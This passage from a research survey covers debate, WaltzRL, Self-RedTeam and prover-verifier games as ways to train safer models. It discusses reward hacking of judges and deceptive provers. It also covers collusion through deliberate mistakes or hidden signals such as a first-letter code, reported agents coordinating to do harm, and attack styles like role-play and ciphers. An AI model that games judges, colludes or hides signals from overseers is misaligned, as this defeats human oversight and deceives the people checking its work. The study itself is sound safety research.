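WaltzRL did best on both measures, whereas the filter made models safer but also more likely to refuse. Ordinary training of one model achieved about 63% of the fall in unsafe answers and 94% of the fall in refusals. The feedback agent mainly helped by cutting unsafe answers from 12.2% to 3.7%, and it stepped in on only 6.7% of ordinary requests. However, the attacks in these tests came from fixed collections, and an attacker that could practise against both agents might succeed more often.

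### Debate

Self-RedTeam and WaltzRL both rely on a judge that can recognise a bad answer. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant for questions where the judge can't do this alone. Two models argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge, and each earns a reward for winning. Irving and colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

A long sum shows why this might work. Alice claims to have added up 1,000 numbers, which would take the judge too long to check. Bob says the total is wrong. Alice has to give a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in the same way. After 10 splits, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge has done 10 small additions instead of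 999. If Alice's total was right, Bob never finds a false subtotal to point to.

Irving and colleagues connected debate with PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. If the number of debate rounds can grow moderately with the size of the problem, a judge can check answers to any problem in this class. However, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any theory of such oversight must centre on learning, because a winning honest strategy may exist without training ever finding it.

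Early experiments with debate were discouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that short debates between people in 2022 didn't significantly improve judges' answers to reading-comprehension questions. A 2023 study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Results in 2024 were better when the debaters had information the judge lacked. These experiments mostly used debaters that hadn't trained for debate. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters in 2026, the answers to mathematics problems became more accurate, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

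Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the most encouraging result so far. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller and weaker Gemini model as the judge. The model being trained plays two roles under different prompts. Alice, the generator, writes a solution, and Bob, the critic, argues against it. The judge votes eight times, and each role's reward is its share of the votes, so if Alice gets six votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The judge is not trained and never sees the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

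When Alice trained without a critic, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, because she was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). With Bob's critiques, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy near its peak is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

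Debate did this only after the researchers restrained the critic. In early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit stopped this, but it also kept Bob from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default. A weaker judge was easier to hack, but adding a round in which Alice answered the critique made up for this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debate training as promising but exploitation of the judge as an unsolved problem. If people do correct themselves better than weak models, as the title states, results with AI judges may understate how much debate can help human judges.

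In prover-verifier games, a closely related method, a prover writes a solution to convince a verifier, usually a smaller model, and the verifier learns to accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones. Some versions add a deceptive prover that is rewarded when the verifier accepts a wrong solution. An honest prover then has a reason to write solutions that even a suspicious and fairly weak reader can check. Because the verifier learns, it can close loopholes that a frozen judge would leave open, but its training requires problems with known answers.

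### When the players help each other

All these designs depend on players that keep trying to expose or correct each other. In the debate that Kenton and colleagues ran, the rewards Alice and Bob get from the judge's votes always add up to 1, so no deal could earn both of them more. That protection against collusion disappears if the rewards don't have a fixed total, or if the models pursue a goal other than reward, such as shielding a copy of themselves from exposure.

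WaltzRL's equations show how easily a shared reward can give agents a reason to collude. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the rewards for labels and formatting are ignored. If the first answer is good, the conversation agent gets 1, the exchange ends and the feedback agent gets nothing, for a total of 1. If the first answer is bad and the revision is good, the conversation agent gets 0 and then 1, and the feedback agent gets 1 for the improvement, for a total of 2. Two agents that each received the total would do best by making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it. Zhang and colleagues write their overall goal as this total, but they update each agent only on its own reward and also train the conversation agent to give good first answers. The first answers improved during training, so the agents don't seem to have learned to make deliberate mistakes.

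Players can also help each other without any deal. Paulus and colleagues warn that when one network plays both attacker and defender, learning to refuse as a defender can make it refuse to write attacks too. The defender then looks safe because nobody is attacking it. They also had to use a version of Llama with its refusals removed as their attacker, because the ordinary version wouldn't write attacks. Giving the players separate weights reduces the problem, but models from one developer may still recognise each other's habits. Anderson describes incidents in which agents from OpenAI, and others from Anthropic, coordinated to do harm. Debaters could in principle also coordinate, using signals that a judge would miss, such as the first-letter code that worried Ngo's reader.

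Honest opponents can leave gaps too. For example, harmful requests might arrive as role-play, as fake research or in a cipher, but the attacker might never try a cipher. The defender learns to resist role-play and fake research, neither player finds a small change that helps, and the training curves go flat. This looks like an equilibrium even though the attacker could still gain by using a cipher, which a true equilibrium would rule out. Self-play left the same kind of gap in KataGo, which had never learned to defend large rings of stones.

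By the end of training in Self-RedTeam, the defender gave harmless answers to nearly 100% of its own attacker's prompts, but X-Teaming attacks succeeded against the three Qwen models in 62% to 80% of attempts. The training game had only one attack and one reply, so the defender had never trained against an opponent that builds up to its request over several turns.

A developer can widen the range of opponents by keeping old attackers in training, training several different ones, or adding exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* proposes using several judges, which makes it harder to win by exploiting the quirks of one. The developer also needs to test whether these methods worked, using opponents that played no part in the training. Ngo suggested a similar test, in which an AI enters an unfamiliar simulated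 world with AIs it has never met, preferably ones trained in very different ways. Once the developer trains the model against the test opponents, it needs new ones for testing.
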